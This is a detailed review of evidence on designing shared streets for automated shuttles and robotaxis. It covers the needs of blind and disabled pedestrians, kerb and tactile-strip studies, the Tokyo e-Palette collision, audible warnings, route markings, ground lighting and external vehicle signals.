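A blind person out alone may use a guide dog or sweep a long cane over the ground ahead. They know they have reached the edge of the pavement when the cane drops off the kerb or knocks against it. To cross, they stand square to the kerb to face straight across the road, listen for a gap in the traffic, and walk to the opposite kerb. Guide dogs learn to keep to the middle of the pavement and to stop at kerbs. Many cane users also follow the building line, the row of walls and shopfronts along the pavement.

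For *Pedestrians with Disabilities and Town and City Streets*, Lawson, Eskytė and colleagues (2022) interviewed 83 people in and around Leeds and Glasgow, most of them disabled, about streets they found difficult. Jeffrey, who has impaired sight, said that without kerbs he could not tell whether he was on a pavement, a traffic island, a cycle lane or the road. Richard's guide dog struggled to work out where to walk in a large open area. Ian got off a bus and walked down the vehicles' part of a shared space until somebody pointed out the line of traffic.

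The researchers recruited people who had had difficulties, so the interviews help explain the problem but cannot show how common it is. *Accounting for the needs of blind and visually impaired people* reports more encouraging results from observing and questioning blind people on streets with and without shared surfaces. They could tell many kinds of paving apart and used them creatively to work out where they were. Its researchers still concluded that a shared space has to keep a safe area for pedestrians. A shuttle follows the same path to within a few centimetres, so a blind person who visits often could learn to keep off it, but only if they can feel something on the ground that marks it.

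### How high a kerb has to be

In 2009 Childs and colleagues at University College London tested kerbs for the charity Guide Dogs. Thirty-six people with impaired sight walked over a laboratory street with kerbs 20 to 120 mm high. Transport Scotland's *Inclusive Kerbs Study* (2025) reports that participants failed to detect the 20 mm kerb 13 times, the 40 mm kerb twice and the 50 mm kerb once, but never missed the 60 mm kerb. In its announcement of the results, *Kerbs need to be at least 60mm high*, Guide Dogs added that shared spaces typically had kerbs of 30 to 50 mm.

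The results for 50 and 60 mm kerbs differ by a single miss, so 60 mm is a cautious minimum rather than a sharp threshold. Participants were also less confident when they approached a kerb from above than from below. Approaching from above is more dangerous, because someone who misses the edge steps into the vehicles' route.

A kerb of 60 mm is a serious obstacle to a wheelchair. For the Scottish study, researchers built an adjustable platform and asked 15 people to cross 14 combinations of kerb shape and height. Eight had impaired sight, five had impaired mobility and two had neither. After each kerb they rated the effort on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire scored here from 0 to 100. These are the average scores for a kerb with a nearly vertical face:

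| Kerb height | People with impaired mobility | Cane and guide-dog users | People with partial sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mm | 15 | 43 | 26 |
| 50 mm | 31 | 31 | 25 |
| 60 mm | 48 | 15 | 16 |
| 100 mm | 67 | 36 | 26 |

Wheelchair users could not cross kerbs of 50 or 60 mm without help or an extra front wheel, which some do not own. One participant thought her guide dog noticed a 25 mm kerb going up but not going down.

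The researchers drew straight lines between their measurements to estimate that kerbs of 40 to 48 mm would demand equal effort from people with impaired sight and people with impaired mobility, but they tested no kerb in that range. A kerb that demands equal effort can still work poorly for both groups. At 50 mm in the table, cane users and people with impaired mobility both score 31, about twice their scores for the heights that suit them best. The mobility average also includes people with walking sticks, who can step over a kerb that stops a wheelchair. A 45 mm kerb might therefore be low enough for some blind people to miss and high enough to stop some wheelchairs.

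### Tactile strips

A strip of textured paving can mark an edge without a step. People feel it underfoot or with a cane, and a wheelchair can roll over it. An adult can step over a strip 400 mm wide, and in *Can shared surfaces be safely negotiated by blind and partially sighted people?*, UCL researchers tested several surfaces of that width and found that none was detected by everyone.

The ribbed "corduroy" strip on Exhibition Road is twice as wide, and a 230 mm drainage channel separates it from the carriageway. MVA Consultancy's *Exhibition Road Corduroy Delineator Testing* reports trials there in December 2010 and March 2011. Seventy-one people with impaired sight each approached the strip four times, at angles between 1 and 35 degrees, which make it harder to detect than a head-on approach does. They detected it in 283 of 284 trials, and the one person who missed it stopped at the drainage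 channel. On average, 28% of participants had crossed more than 400 mm of the strip before they noticed it, which helps explain why the narrower strips failed.

All 42 people in a second group, who used wheelchairs or walking aids, pushed prams or pulled luggage, managed to cross the strip. Most of those who found it awkward had luggage or prams.

These results are good, but the conditions were easier than on an ordinary day. Barriers kept out traffic and the public, the council had temporarily concreted over the tree pits, and participants had felt the paving beforehand. Even so, 18 of them stopped at least once at something other than the strip.

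### The Holmes survey

Lord Holmes, who is blind, ran the best-known survey of opinion on shared space, *Accidents by Design*, online in March and April 2015. Road Safety GB's *Shared spaces cause ‘confusion, chaos and catastrophe’* (2015) reports 852 responses, 614 of them complete. Of the respondents, 63% reported a negative experience of shared space and 35% said they actively avoided it.

Drivers, cyclists and parents of young children answered the survey as well as disabled people, and Holmes told the House of Lords that all these groups were negative. He also called the 35% ["over a third of the population"](). That does not follow, because people chose whether to answer a survey on a controversial subject, and those with bad experiences had more reason to do so.

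The avoidance is still plausible. For *In My Way* (2025), the Royal National Institute of Blind People (RNIB) surveyed 1,197 people with sight loss in February 2025, and 70% said they avoided paths shared with cyclists or e-scooters. These respondents were also volunteers, but if even part of this avoidance extends to shuttles, a count of conflicts in the finished street will miss many of the people most at risk.

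### The e-Palette accident in Tokyo

The e-Palette is an electric shuttle that Toyota adapted to carry athletes around their village at the 2020 Olympic and Paralympic Games. On 26 August 2021, one hit a pedestrian while turning right at a junction without traffic signals. According to an analysis published four days later (Toyota, 2021), the shuttle had first detected a person in the junction and stopped. The operator judged that it was safe to go and restarted it, then checked the junction and began to slow down manually. The sensors detected a pedestrian coming towards the junction and the automatic brakes came on. The operator also applied the emergency brakes, but the shuttle did not stop in time.

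The shuttle hit Aramitsu Kitazono, a visually impaired member of Japan's judo team, who was walking alone. BBC News' *Tokyo 2020* reports that he had cuts and bruises and had to miss his event. In an earlier account, reported in Autoblog's *Toyota restarts self driving vehicles in Olympic village* (2021), Toyota's president, Akio Toyoda, said that the operator was turning the shuttle with a joystick and that it was moving at 1 or 2 km/h when it hit Kitazono.

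On either account, a person decided to restart the shuttle, so the accident is weak evidence about automated driving. It does show that a vehicle can detect someone too late to avoid hitting them. It also shows the danger of a vehicle that stops and then moves off, because a blind pedestrian cannot see the wheels turn and needs to hear them. Toyota did not say whether Kitazono heard the shuttle.

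Two guides were on duty at the junction. Toyota concluded that they could not watch everyone moving in several directions, and that they had no adequate way to coordinate with the operators. The service resumed on 31 August with these changes:

- Operators controlled acceleration, braking and stopping by hand.
- Each shuttle carried two safety staff instead of one, as Insurance Journal's *Toyota to Restart Paralympic Village Driverless Vehicles Following Accident* (2021) reports.
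- Toyota made the approach-warning sound louder.
- The number of guides at junctions rose from six to more than 20, with some directing vehicles and others directing pedestrians in place of traffic signals.
- The organisers explained the village's traffic rules to the teams again.

Manual control is the least convincing of these changes, because the operator had restarted the shuttle just before the collision. The extra guides addressed the cause more directly, but a town cannot post 20 people in its high street every day. It could instead install signals that people can hear and feel at the main crossing points.

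### Hearing a nearly silent vehicle

A light strip like the Sydney pod's is useless to someone who cannot see it. A blind person can hear a petrol or diesel vehicle slow down, wait and pull away. An electric shuttle that has stopped to let them cross may make no sound, so they can't tell whether it is waiting or has gone.

Since July 2021, new electric and hybrid vehicles in Britain have had to make an artificial sound at low speed. RNIB supports this if the sound is directional, distinctive and loud enough to stand out from street noise. RNIB gives the minimum as 56 decibels at 50 metres, but the international standard, UN Regulation 138, sets its levels at 2 metres. The regulation requires 56 decibels at 20 km/h and only 50 at 10 km/h, and it allows vehicles to be silent when stationary.

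Sound from a small source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A shuttle that just meets the standard at 10 km/h therefore produces about 36 decibels at 10 metres, compared with about 60 for ordinary conversation at one metre. In a busy square, a blind person would probably not hear it coming.

An operator can raise the volume, as Toyota did, but everyone at the café tables then hears it a dozen times an hour. A more targeted option is to play a short, distinctive sound just before the shuttle moves off and another while it waits for someone. Sounds that cover a wide range of frequencies are easier to locate than a single tone. The shuttle still needs lights for people who cannot hear it. *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (2026) examines both kinds of signal with deaf and hard-of-hearing people, and *Exploring the Impacts of Background Noise on Auditory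 Stimuli of Audio-Visual eHMIs* (2026) considers how background noise affects such signals.

### Whether the vehicle recognises people

A blind person who cannot detect an automated vehicle depends on it to detect them. Before London's public robotaxi pilots, RNIB asked companies for clear evidence that their cars respond reliably to long canes, guide dogs and people who step into the road to get round an obstruction. In RNIB's 2025 survey, 92% of respondents had been forced into the road by obstacles.

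A blind person usually stands still at the edge and listens. Software that looks for forward movement, as Waymo's does, could easily treat this as waiting for the car to pass. In *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'* (Giles, 2026), the artist and programmer Joseph Wilk says that the software often classifies wheelchairs as bicycles. He gives no figures, but such an error would matter because the software may expect a bicycle to go faster and turn less sharply than a wheelchair.

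Robotaxis have no driver who might refuse a disabled passenger's guide dog, as some taxi drivers do, but they also have no driver to help someone find the car or use a ramp. *Waymo's Nevada Rollout Violates Accessibility Law, Disability Activist Claims* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Waymo says it plans to comply with the law in Nevada.

### Older people, children and people with learning disabilities

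There is much less evidence about these groups. The UK government's *Updating guidance on the accessible public realm* notes that British guidance on accessible streets concentrates on wheelchair users and people with impaired sight. In the 2012 survey by Kaparias and colleagues, people over 50 were less comfortable in shared space. Brenda, an older woman interviewed by Lawson and colleagues, worried about cyclists coming up behind her because they knew she was there but she didn't know they were. A quiet shuttle could cause the same worry, and adding a sound would help her as well as blind people.

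Mary, a wheelchair user with learning disabilities, described a path in Leeds with one side for pedestrians and one for cyclists. Only parts of it had a sign on the ground, so she sometimes used the wrong side, and cyclists shouted at her to move. She could not get out of the way quickly because a sloping concrete lip between the two sides would have tipped her chair. Her account is a reason to make any marking continuous, so that people don't have to remember a symbol they passed earlier.

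Lawson and colleagues interviewed nobody under 18 and heard about children only from parents and other carers. A designer should not assume that young children will understand a light or keep off a marked strip. Some will treat the shuttle as a game, as two boys did in La Rochelle. Low speeds and clear sight lines are safer for children because they do not depend on the child's judgement.

### Layouts that work for both wheelchair and cane users

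Blind people need an edge they can follow along the street, while wheelchair users need to cross that edge. A kerb of 60 mm or more can serve both if it has flush gaps with tactile paving at the crossing points, but wheelchair users then have to detour to a gap. *Common kerb profiles*, by the disabled cyclists' charity Wheels for Wellbeing, accepts that streets need continuous tactile edges even though any raised edge can catch a wheel. Wheelchair users in the Scottish research feared becoming trapped between the kerbs of a cycle lane, and a shuttle lane could trap them in the same way.

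An 800 mm tactile strip avoids the detour and is the better choice where vehicles are few and slow. It should mark off a protected walking strip along the buildings, where blind people can follow the walls, but this works only if the walking strip stays clear. Larry, another of Lawson and colleagues' interviewees, could not use his high street because café tables stood against the building line. The tables can go between the walking strip and the tactile paving, or behind a solid barrier that a cane user can follow like a wall.

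A 12-metre street with a 3.1-metre shuttle lane down the middle has 4.45 metres on each side, which leaves 2 metres for walking and 1.65 metres for tables after the tactile strip. On a 6-metre street, a central lane leaves only 65 centimetres of clear walking space on each side, too narrow for a wheelchair. Moving the lane against one wall leaves a 2.1-metre walking strip on the other side, but this can work only where no doors open onto the lane.

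A blind person also needs a dependable place to cross the lane. A shuttle can stop at a tactile crossing on every trip, whether or not its sensors detect anyone waiting. Two 8-second stops would lengthen the 108-second trip through a 300-metre space to 124 seconds. Robotaxis and human drivers may not stop as reliably, so a street that admits them needs a signal crossing with a control that people can feel and a sound.

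## Marking the vehicle's path

A council can mark a vehicle's path without keeping people off it by painting two lines across a square, laying a strip of different paving or setting lights into the ground. Sighted people can then see where the vehicle will go before it arrives. Blind people can't use paint or lights, so a marked street still needs edges they can feel.

Marking suits shuttles best, because a contractor can copy the path from the engineers' map onto the paving. For a robotaxi, a designer can mark only the strip it has to stay inside, and that marking is accurate only if the operator has set the same limit in the car's software.

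Most people are used to streets where a marked strip is for vehicles, so they may mistake a line meant to show the vehicle's path for a rule about who goes first.

### The CityMobil2 questionnaire

For the CityMobil2 project, Merat, Louw and colleagues (2018) questioned 664 pedestrians and cyclists about this between November 2014 and February 2016, with 204 in La Rochelle, 145 in Lausanne and 315 in Trikala. Their paper is *What externally presented information do VRUs require* ("VRUs" are vulnerable road users). All the respondents had ridden in one of the project's ten-passenger shuttles, which travelled at around 10 km/h, and 82% had encountered one between one and five times.

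Each participant saw two photographs of people near a shuttle, both taken on parts of the La Rochelle route without road markings. The researchers edited one to show a marked lane and varied which photograph came first. For each photograph, participants rated how safe they would feel compared with meeting a human-driven vehicle, and said whether they or the shuttle had priority.

The average safety rating was 2.03 with the markings and 1.80 without, where higher is safer. The article gives the scale's length and labels only in a separate appendix. The averages alone therefore don't show whether people felt safer near a shuttle than near an ordinary car, only that they rated the marked lane safer.

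The size of this effect is unclear because two of the published figures are inconsistent. The article reports a partial eta squared of .08, which would mean that the markings accounted for 8% of the variation in ratings that the rest of the analysis left unexplained. But it also reports F(1,659) = 5.27, which implies a small effect, with a partial eta squared of 5.27 / (5.27 + 659), or about .008 (less than 1%).

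Separate tests for each city suggest that the effect varied widely. The same calculation gives about 2% in Trikala, 9% in La Rochelle and 24% in Lausanne. Those tests did not adjust for age and gender, which may partly explain why their results differ from the overall one. The Lausanne shuttle ran on a university campus, and over half the people questioned there were aged 18 to 24.

The answers about priority changed more clearly. In all three cities, people were more likely to think the shuttle had priority when it had a marked lane, and most thought they themselves had priority when it did not. People in Trikala were divided about who had priority in the marked lane.

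Markings raised safety ratings least in Trikala, where the shuttle had a reserved lane for most of its route. People there had seen the shuttle cross junctions and mix with traffic, so they may have trusted the marked lines less. They may also have judged a photograph of a French street differently from one of their own streets. The questionnaire can't separate these explanations.

Merat and colleagues questioned only people who had chosen to ride, so their sample leaves out anyone who avoided the shuttle. The edited photograph also showed what looked like a traffic lane. A fainter marking might reassure people less, but it might also make fewer of them think the shuttle had priority.

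### Reassurance and priority

In these two results, a line makes people feel somewhat safer but also leads many of them to treat the ground inside it as belonging to the vehicle.

Marking a vehicle's path most helps the people outside it, because they can see that they are clear of the route. It is worse for people who would have stood, talked or played on the path, because they now feel in the way. If everyone keeps out of a shuttle's marked lane all day, they lose about as much of the street as they would to a fence, although the lane is nearly always empty.

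An operator may welcome this, because people would block the shuttle less often. Whether a council should welcome it depends on what people do in the street. If most of them are walking through, they lose little by keeping off the line except to cross. But if the council rebuilt a square so that people would linger in the middle, a marked lane there works against that purpose.

The marking can also mislead people about the law. In an Australian shared zone, pedestrians keep their priority even on a painted strip, so someone who steps back because they think the strip is the shuttle's gives up that priority without knowing it. On an unmarked surface, people may instead expect priority that a vehicle does not give them, and Merat and colleagues warn that this could lead to conflicts.

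People may not behave the way they say they would about priority. In the film of Trikala's route, people crossed ahead of the shuttle almost six times as often as they stopped for it. A marked lane may discourage people from standing in the shuttle's path more than from crossing it, but none of these studies measured that.

### Patterned paving in Seoul

Since 2013, Seoul's city government has been converting narrow streets without pavements into "pedestrian priority streets", mainly by printing coloured patterns on the asphalt. The designers wanted the pattern to cover the full width, so that the whole street would look like a place to walk. Many residents wanted a separate walking zone, and several districts changed the plans. As a result, some streets have patterned edges and a plain asphalt middle that looks like a road.

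Lee and Kim (2021), in *Perceived Safety and Pedestrian Performance in Pedestrian Priority Streets (PPSs) in Seoul*, compared three of these designs with an ordinary back street. They put a 360-degree camera at the side of each street and drove a car past it at 30 km/h, one metre away. Fifty people, mostly students, watched the films in a headset and rated each street from 1 (very dangerous) to 7 (very safe). The researchers also filmed the streets from above for 14 hours one day and traced 273 walking routes from 15 minutes of the afternoon footage.

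| Paving | Street width | Vehicles an hour | Felt safety (1 to 7) | Share of walking in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary asphalt | 7 m | 270 | 2.70 | 16% |
| Pattern across the full width | about 6 m | 64 | 3.68 | 36% |
| Pattern across the full width, edges in a different colour | 8 m | 192 | 4.88 | 13% |
| Patterned edges, plain asphalt middle | 10 m | 136 | 4.96 | 22% |

People felt safest on the two streets that set the edges apart, and walked in the middle most on the street that did not. The CityMobil2 answers showed the same trade-off, which here appears in where people actually walked. Neither street with distinct edges differed significantly from the ordinary street in how much people used the middle. On the street with the asphalt middle, three or four parked cars also pushed people out from the edge, so the 22% probably overstates how freely they walked.

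However, the streets also differed in traffic and width. The one where people used the middle most had the least traffic, with a vehicle about every 56 seconds, compared with every 13 seconds on the ordinary street. People might have walked in the middle whatever the paving. That street was also the narrowest, and 14 of the 23 people interviewed afterwards said that width had affected their ratings. Lee and Kim studied only one street of each type, so they could not separate the effects of paving, traffic and width.

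Twelve interviewees felt safer with separate walking zones, while nine thought that a clear zone for pedestrians would encourage drivers to speed up or to park on it. There is some evidence for the concern about speed. Lee and Kim (2019), in *Shared Space and Pedestrian Safety*, had measured traffic on nine of the streets before and after their conversion in 2014. Average speed rose from 17.5 to 21.8 km/h on streets with patterned edges and an asphalt middle, and did not change significantly where the pattern covered the full width.

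The paving probably caused only part of that rise. Speeds on similar streets nearby also went up, from 18.9 to 21.7 km/h. One of the three streets with an asphalt middle became slightly slower, and one busy street accounted for nearly two-thirds of the vehicles in the average. When the researchers adjusted for street width, traffic and pedestrian numbers, the asphalt middle was still associated with speeds about 3 km/h higher.

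About a year after the work finished, 819 residents and workers answered a survey for the same study. On streets with an asphalt middle, 28% thought the risk of a collision had fallen, compared with 46% on streets where the pattern covered the full width but hinted at a walking strip. The people wearing headsets had rated the asphalt middle at least as highly as the hinted strip, but they saw every car pass at the same speed.

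The headset test is closer to what happens with a shuttle, because engineers set the shuttle's speed and it will not go faster when the paving looks like a road. Pedestrians will still see a strip for vehicles, so they should keep to the edges. If vans and taxis use the same street, a designer also has to expect their drivers to speed up.

### Lights on the ground

A shuttle may need its route for only a few seconds every five minutes. Lights can mark the route for just those seconds, whereas paint marks it all day.

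In the virtual-reality study of 25 people in Sydney, Wang and colleagues tested four designs. One was a pulsing band of light on the front of the pod. The other three combined the band with a glow over the pod's whole body, waves of light projected around the pod, or paving tiles that lit up as the pod rolled over them. Participants had learned beforehand that the band meant the pod would stop for them. They liked the tiles most, with an average rank of 1.84, where 1 was best and 4 was worst. The waves averaged 2.32, the band alone 2.80 and the glow 3.04.

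People liked the lit tiles best, but there is no good evidence that the tiles made them feel safer than the light band on the vehicle alone. The researchers report no significant difference in felt safety between the two. Ratings did differ across the four designs, mainly because the glowing pod scored worse than both the tiles and the band alone. Eight people took the glow as a request to move, and some compared the pod to an emergency vehicle.

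How people interpreted the tiles is more useful to a designer. The idea came from a workshop where someone mentioned sea creatures that leave a trail of ink. The lights were not meant to predict anything, but participants often took them for the pod's planned path. One said that they would "make sure you don't stand on this path". People seem inclined to treat any light on the ground near a vehicle as a forecast of its path, and some will treat it as an instruction to keep off.

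If people will read the lights that way, the lights should extend ahead of the vehicle. A shuttle travelling at 10 km/h needs about 2.7 metres to stop. At that speed it covers the same distance in one second, so lights that reach no further give people very little time to react. Someone walking slowly, at 0.7 metres per second, takes about 2.2 seconds to get from the middle of a 3.1-metre lane to its edge. Lights that show the shuttle's next three seconds of travel, or about 8.3 metres, leave that person 0.8 seconds to notice them.

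Yue and colleagues also chose three seconds of travel as the length of the paths that their simulated vehicles projected onto the ground. With one vehicle present, 14 of their 18 participants immediately understood that the light showed its path. The marked ground was only a few metres long and moved with the vehicle, yet eight participants still felt that it invaded their space. Even a brief marking can therefore make a vehicle's path clearer at the expense of pedestrians' sense of space. The participants weren't wrong about priority either, because the researchers had designed the projection so that pedestrians could choose to let the vehicle go first, instead of having it always yield. The study compared projections with plain vehicles only when several vehicles were moving at once, so the benefit for a single shuttle is less certain.

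Lights can also draw people's eyes away from the vehicle. *ARCAS* (2025), a paper about an augmented-reality warning system, describes an earlier prototype that projected parallel lines in front of a vehicle and changed their spacing with its speed. Pedestrians decided more quickly whether to cross but often watched the lines instead of the vehicle. It also notes that people find lights built into the road reliable and easy to read, but that the lights are expensive to install.

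For a shuttle on a fixed route, lights in the paving have a practical advantage over a projector, because the council can switch them on from the street. With twelve shuttles an hour, lighting each stretch for 30 seconds before each one arrived would leave it dark for 54 minutes of every hour. A robotaxi, which has no fixed route, would have to carry a projector.

Neither kind of light will help someone who is looking at a phone. In *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (Del Re, Certad and colleagues, 2025), ten people repeatedly crossed the fixed route of a small remote-controlled robot on a campus in Linz, Austria, while answering quiz questions on a phone. They stopped for the robot in 3% of encounters without a warning and in 18% with a warning from the robot, the phone or both. The experiment tested warnings, not markings, but by the later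 crossings the participants must have known the robot's route, and they still rarely waited.

### Width, contrast and position

A marking should show the full width the vehicle needs, including a margin. For the Oslo shuttle, two lines 3.1 metres apart would leave half a metre on each side of the vehicle. A single centre line costs less, but it doesn't show how far the vehicle extends to either side, and someone standing a metre from the line would still be in the way.

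The marked path needs to be wider on bends, because the rear wheels cut inside the path of the front ones by roughly *L*²/(2*R*), where *L* is the distance between the axles and *R* the radius of the bend. A shuttle with axles 3 metres apart that steers only its front wheels needs about 45 centimetres of extra width on a bend with a 10-metre radius. If the painted lines stay 3.1 metres apart, people standing on the inside of the bend can't tell that nearly all of the margin there has gone.

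Making the strip wider than that also has a drawback, since people may keep off all of it. A strip for robotaxis has to be wide enough for them to pass a stopped vehicle, which on many streets would take up most of the space between the walking edges. A line along a walking strip or round a seating area, showing people where robotaxis never go, may be more useful than an outline of the robotaxi strip.

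Strong contrast makes a marking easier to see at dusk, in rain or with partial sight, but it also makes the strip look more like a road. Seoul's asphalt middles are the extreme case, because they use one material for vehicles and another for people. A designer who wants people to keep using the whole street can continue the same paving across it and show the route with two thin lines or a row of studs. This suggestion is inferred from how people responded to the stronger designs, as none of the studies compared thin lines with a full strip.

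Texture matters as well as colour. If the vehicle's strip is smooth and the rest of the square is rough stone, people with wheelchairs, prams or suitcases will probably choose the strip. A better design gives them a smooth route elsewhere and keeps the vehicle's path no more comfortable than its surroundings.

Bands of paving that run across the street may help where human drivers also use it. Only one of the Seoul streets had bold cross-lines along its length. Average speed on that street fell from 18.1 to 17.0 km/h, which was not a statistically significant change, while average speed on the comparison street rose by a quarter. Residents of the street with cross-lines were also the most likely to say that the risk of a collision had fallen. But this is only one street, and most of the streets without cross-lines had an asphalt middle, so the Seoul data cannot show which feature mattered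 more. Cross-bands may also be preferable because they look less like a traffic lane.

The best position for the marked path is where the vehicle passes the fewest doors, seats and other places where people stop. The designer and the operator have to choose it together, because a marking that doesn't match the vehicle's route is worse than no marking. If the operator moves the route half a metre on its map but the paint stays where it was, people will stand just outside the old line and be in the shuttle's way. A council can use temporary paint for the first months and lay permanent paving once the route has settled.

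### Marking all or part of the route

A continuous marking shows clearly where the vehicle goes, but it divides the street from end to end. Marking only some places keeps more of the surface open, though people may then assume the vehicle stays out of the unmarked parts.

Light rail offers a partial precedent. In the Helsinki region, brown paving and a white tram symbol mark the places where people cross the tracks, and pedestrians and cyclists there must always give way, according to *Crossing points*, a page from the public transport authority HSL. The authority can mark only the crossings because the rails show the rest of the route. Rails don't prevent every collision, though. Del Re and colleagues cite research in which many accidents between trams and pedestrians happened near stops, where trams move slowly and people cross where they like. A shuttle has no rails, so a designer who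 copies the Helsinki approach has to show the shuttle's route another way.

Short marks at regular intervals can show the vehicle's path on a straight stretch, because people can fill in a straight line between two marks they can see. Lines should be continuous on bends, where people can't do this, and also beside seating, at doorways and corners that hide the vehicle, and where it enters the space. In a crowd, people standing on a marking hide it from everyone behind them. Where this happens often, the route also needs something above head height, such as a row of lamp posts or trees along its edge.

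Marking only parts of the path works less well for people who find symbols hard to remember, like the wheelchair user in Leeds. A thin continuous line with bolder marks at the risky points would probably work better for them than isolated symbols, and it takes up less of the street than a full strip of contrasting paving.

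## Telling people with signs and signals on the vehicle

A marked path doesn't show people crossing it whether a shuttle is coming or has detected them. Signs in the street and external signals on the vehicle (eHMIs) can provide some of this information.

### Signs in the street

There is little evidence on how well signs work around automated vehicles. Merat and colleagues mention that La Rochelle and Trikala had new traffic signals to help the shuttles mix with other traffic, but they don't report whether people noticed or understood them. Even with the new signals, people in Trikala seemed confused when the shuttle ignored the ordinary traffic lights. The Sydney interviewees who asked for signs never saw any, and the CityMobil2 photographs differed only in their lane markings. The case for signs therefore rests on people's requests and on how signs work in general.

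A sign at the entrance is most useful where people expect no traffic, such as a pedestrian street that allows a shuttle. It tells them to expect a vehicle, but not when one will come. Walking a 300-metre street takes about three and a half minutes. If a shuttle enters from each end every ten minutes and takes 108 seconds to get through, a pedestrian will meet no shuttle on about four walks in ten. Regular visitors may well stop paying attention to the sign because they so often see no shuttle.

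A sign that lights up only when a shuttle is near would avoid this. The council could use the shuttle's position to switch it on, as with lights in the paving, and put it at a corner or doorway where people can't see the shuttle coming. People who don't look up still wouldn't see it.

Signs about priority are harder to get right where no law sets who goes first. On a British high street, a sign saying that automated vehicles will give way would only describe how the operator had programmed them. A software update like the one that made Waymo's cars more assertive could make the sign wrong. A council that wants such a sign should first write the behaviour into its agreement with the operator. It also needs authorisation from the Department for Transport for any traffic sign that the national regulations don't prescribe.

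### The messages people want from the vehicle

In the CityMobil2 questionnaire, people rated from 1 to 5 how important it was to receive each of five kinds of information from the shuttle. They did this once for the photograph without lane markings and once for the photograph with them.

| Information | Without markings | With markings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is turning | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Whether it is stopping | 3.99 | 3.88 |
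| Whether it has detected me | 3.93 | 3.87 |
| Whether it is about to start moving | 3.88 | 3.84 |
| How fast it is going | 3.64 | 3.60 |

The markings made a statistically significant difference only to the ratings for turning and stopping. The rating for turning fell the most, which makes sense because a marked lane already shows where the shuttle will turn. But it fell by only a fifth of a point, so people who can see the lane still want the vehicle to signal.

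The average scores don't support the claim in the article's abstract that detection is the most important message. Without markings, turning and stopping both scored slightly higher than detection, and with markings, detection and stopping scored almost the same. People in La Rochelle did rank detection and turning highest. People in Trikala had no clear preference, and markings made no difference to how much they wanted information. Speed scored lowest overall, probably because people can see for themselves that a shuttle is moving at 10 km/h.

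The respondents also chose between lights, sounds, text and speech for each message. In general they preferred lights and beeps to words, but the cities disagreed about which to use:

| Message | La Rochelle | Lausanne | Trikala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning | Light | Light | Light |
| Stopping | No clear preference | Light | Light rather than speech |
| "I have detected you" | Sound | Light | Sound |
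| About to start moving | Sound | No clear preference | Sound |

Respondents in all three cities wanted a light to signal turning, and vehicles already have indicators. In La Rochelle and Trikala, they wanted a sound to show that the vehicle had detected them and another signal by sound when it was about to move off, perhaps because a sound reaches people who are looking elsewhere. In Lausanne, the mostly young campus respondents preferred a light for detection. A shuttle that already needs a sound for blind people could also use it to signal moving off without going against the majority in any of the three cities.

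In *Autonomous Vehicles Drive into Shared Spaces*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) asked 31 people in Europe, most of whom already knew about shared space, what they expect from human drivers. As pedestrians, they most often chose hand gestures, nods and eye contact. These gestures were mainly for suggestions, such as "you go first", and thanks. To learn what the driver was about to do, pedestrians relied on the turn signal and the car's movement. Cyclists chose the turn signal most often overall. An automated vehicle can already show what it is about to do without new equipment, so it mainly lacks a way to offer someone else the right of way.

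### The Delft experiment

Feng, Farah and van Arem (2023), in *Effect of eHMI on pedestrian road crossing behavior in shared space*, tested two signals that invite pedestrians to cross. They built a virtual copy of the Marineterrein, an Amsterdam district with narrow streets and no obvious right of way. The 54 participants (53 according to the abstract) wore a headset and physically walked across the virtual road. Each crossed once in front of a plain automated vehicle, once in front of one showing a green pedestrian symbol on its windscreen, and once in front of one projecting a green zebra crossing onto the road. The researchers had explained the signals beforehand and told participants to cross at the last moment they felt safe.

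The signals did not significantly change when people set off, how long they took to cross or how fast they walked, but participants spent less time watching the vehicle when it had either signal. Thirty-two participants chose the zebra as the more useful and understandable signal, and 21 chose the pedestrian symbol.

Feng and colleagues suggest that the vehicle's low speed and its distance mattered more than the signals. The timing of the experiment points to a simpler explanation, which is that most participants had decided to cross before the signal appeared. The vehicle started 30 metres away at 15 km/h, slowed to 10 km/h when it was 15 metres away, and showed its signal only at 5.6 metres. At those speeds, the signal came on almost seven seconds after the vehicle set off, but participants decided to cross after 1.3 to 1.5 seconds on average, when the vehicle was still about 24 metres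 away.

The experiment shows that people will cross in front of a slow, distant vehicle without waiting for a message. It provides little evidence on whether a message would help someone hesitating with the vehicle 5 metres away, and Feng and colleagues recommend testing closer encounters. The shorter looking time could mean that a clear signal saves people from having to study the vehicle, or that it leads them to stop watching the vehicle too soon.

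### Clear in videos, less clear outdoors

*External Human–Machine Interfaces for Automated Vehicles in Shared Spaces* (Brill, Payre and colleagues, 2023) reviewed research published up to March 2023. It found 137 papers on external signals in general but little on shared spaces. Eleven of the shared-space studies it reviewed used abstract lights, with mixed results.

In four online surveys, people watched videos of vehicles whose lights showed that the vehicle was automated, intended to yield or had detected someone. They found the lights clear even the first time. Results were worse outdoors. In a study on a university campus, a hidden driver operated a vehicle made to look automated. Participants did not find its lights intuitive and felt less safe than with an ordinary car. However, few believed that the vehicle was driving itself, so the study is an imperfect test of how people respond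 to automated vehicles. In another campus study, neither a red and green sign nor a pair of eyes that opened and closed had a significant effect on how people crossed. Some crossed against the stop signal, probably because the vehicle was small and travelled at less than 5 metres per second (18 km/h).

This makes sense if people mainly judge a vehicle by how it moves. Brill and colleagues cite a virtual-reality study of 18 encounters with a pod, in which people felt safer when the pod was further away or slower, and distance mattered more than speed. Observers also saw few explicit messages in ordinary traffic. Drivers and pedestrians exchanged explicit messages in 17% of encounters in the British car park study described earlier, and in 4% on a conventional road in another study. People communicate more in places without clear priority, but they manage most encounters without explicit messages.

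There is better evidence that signals affect how safe people feel. In *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians* (Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues, 2018), 24 people met vehicles in a car park, where it is often unclear who goes first. A strip of lights at the top of the windscreen showed that the vehicle was in automated mode. The strip widened when the vehicle was about to yield and shrank when it was about to drive on. People felt significantly less safe with an apparently automated vehicle that had no lights than with either an ordinary car or the same vehicle with lights. However, a human was secretly driving the vehicle. Participants also had a short training course first, which passers-by in a square would not get.

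People seem to need to learn new light patterns. In one virtual-reality study in the Coventry review, a slowly pulsing light band affected when people crossed only after a block of trials. Flashing headlights, which they already knew, had an effect the first time.

### When a signal is wrong or too persuasive

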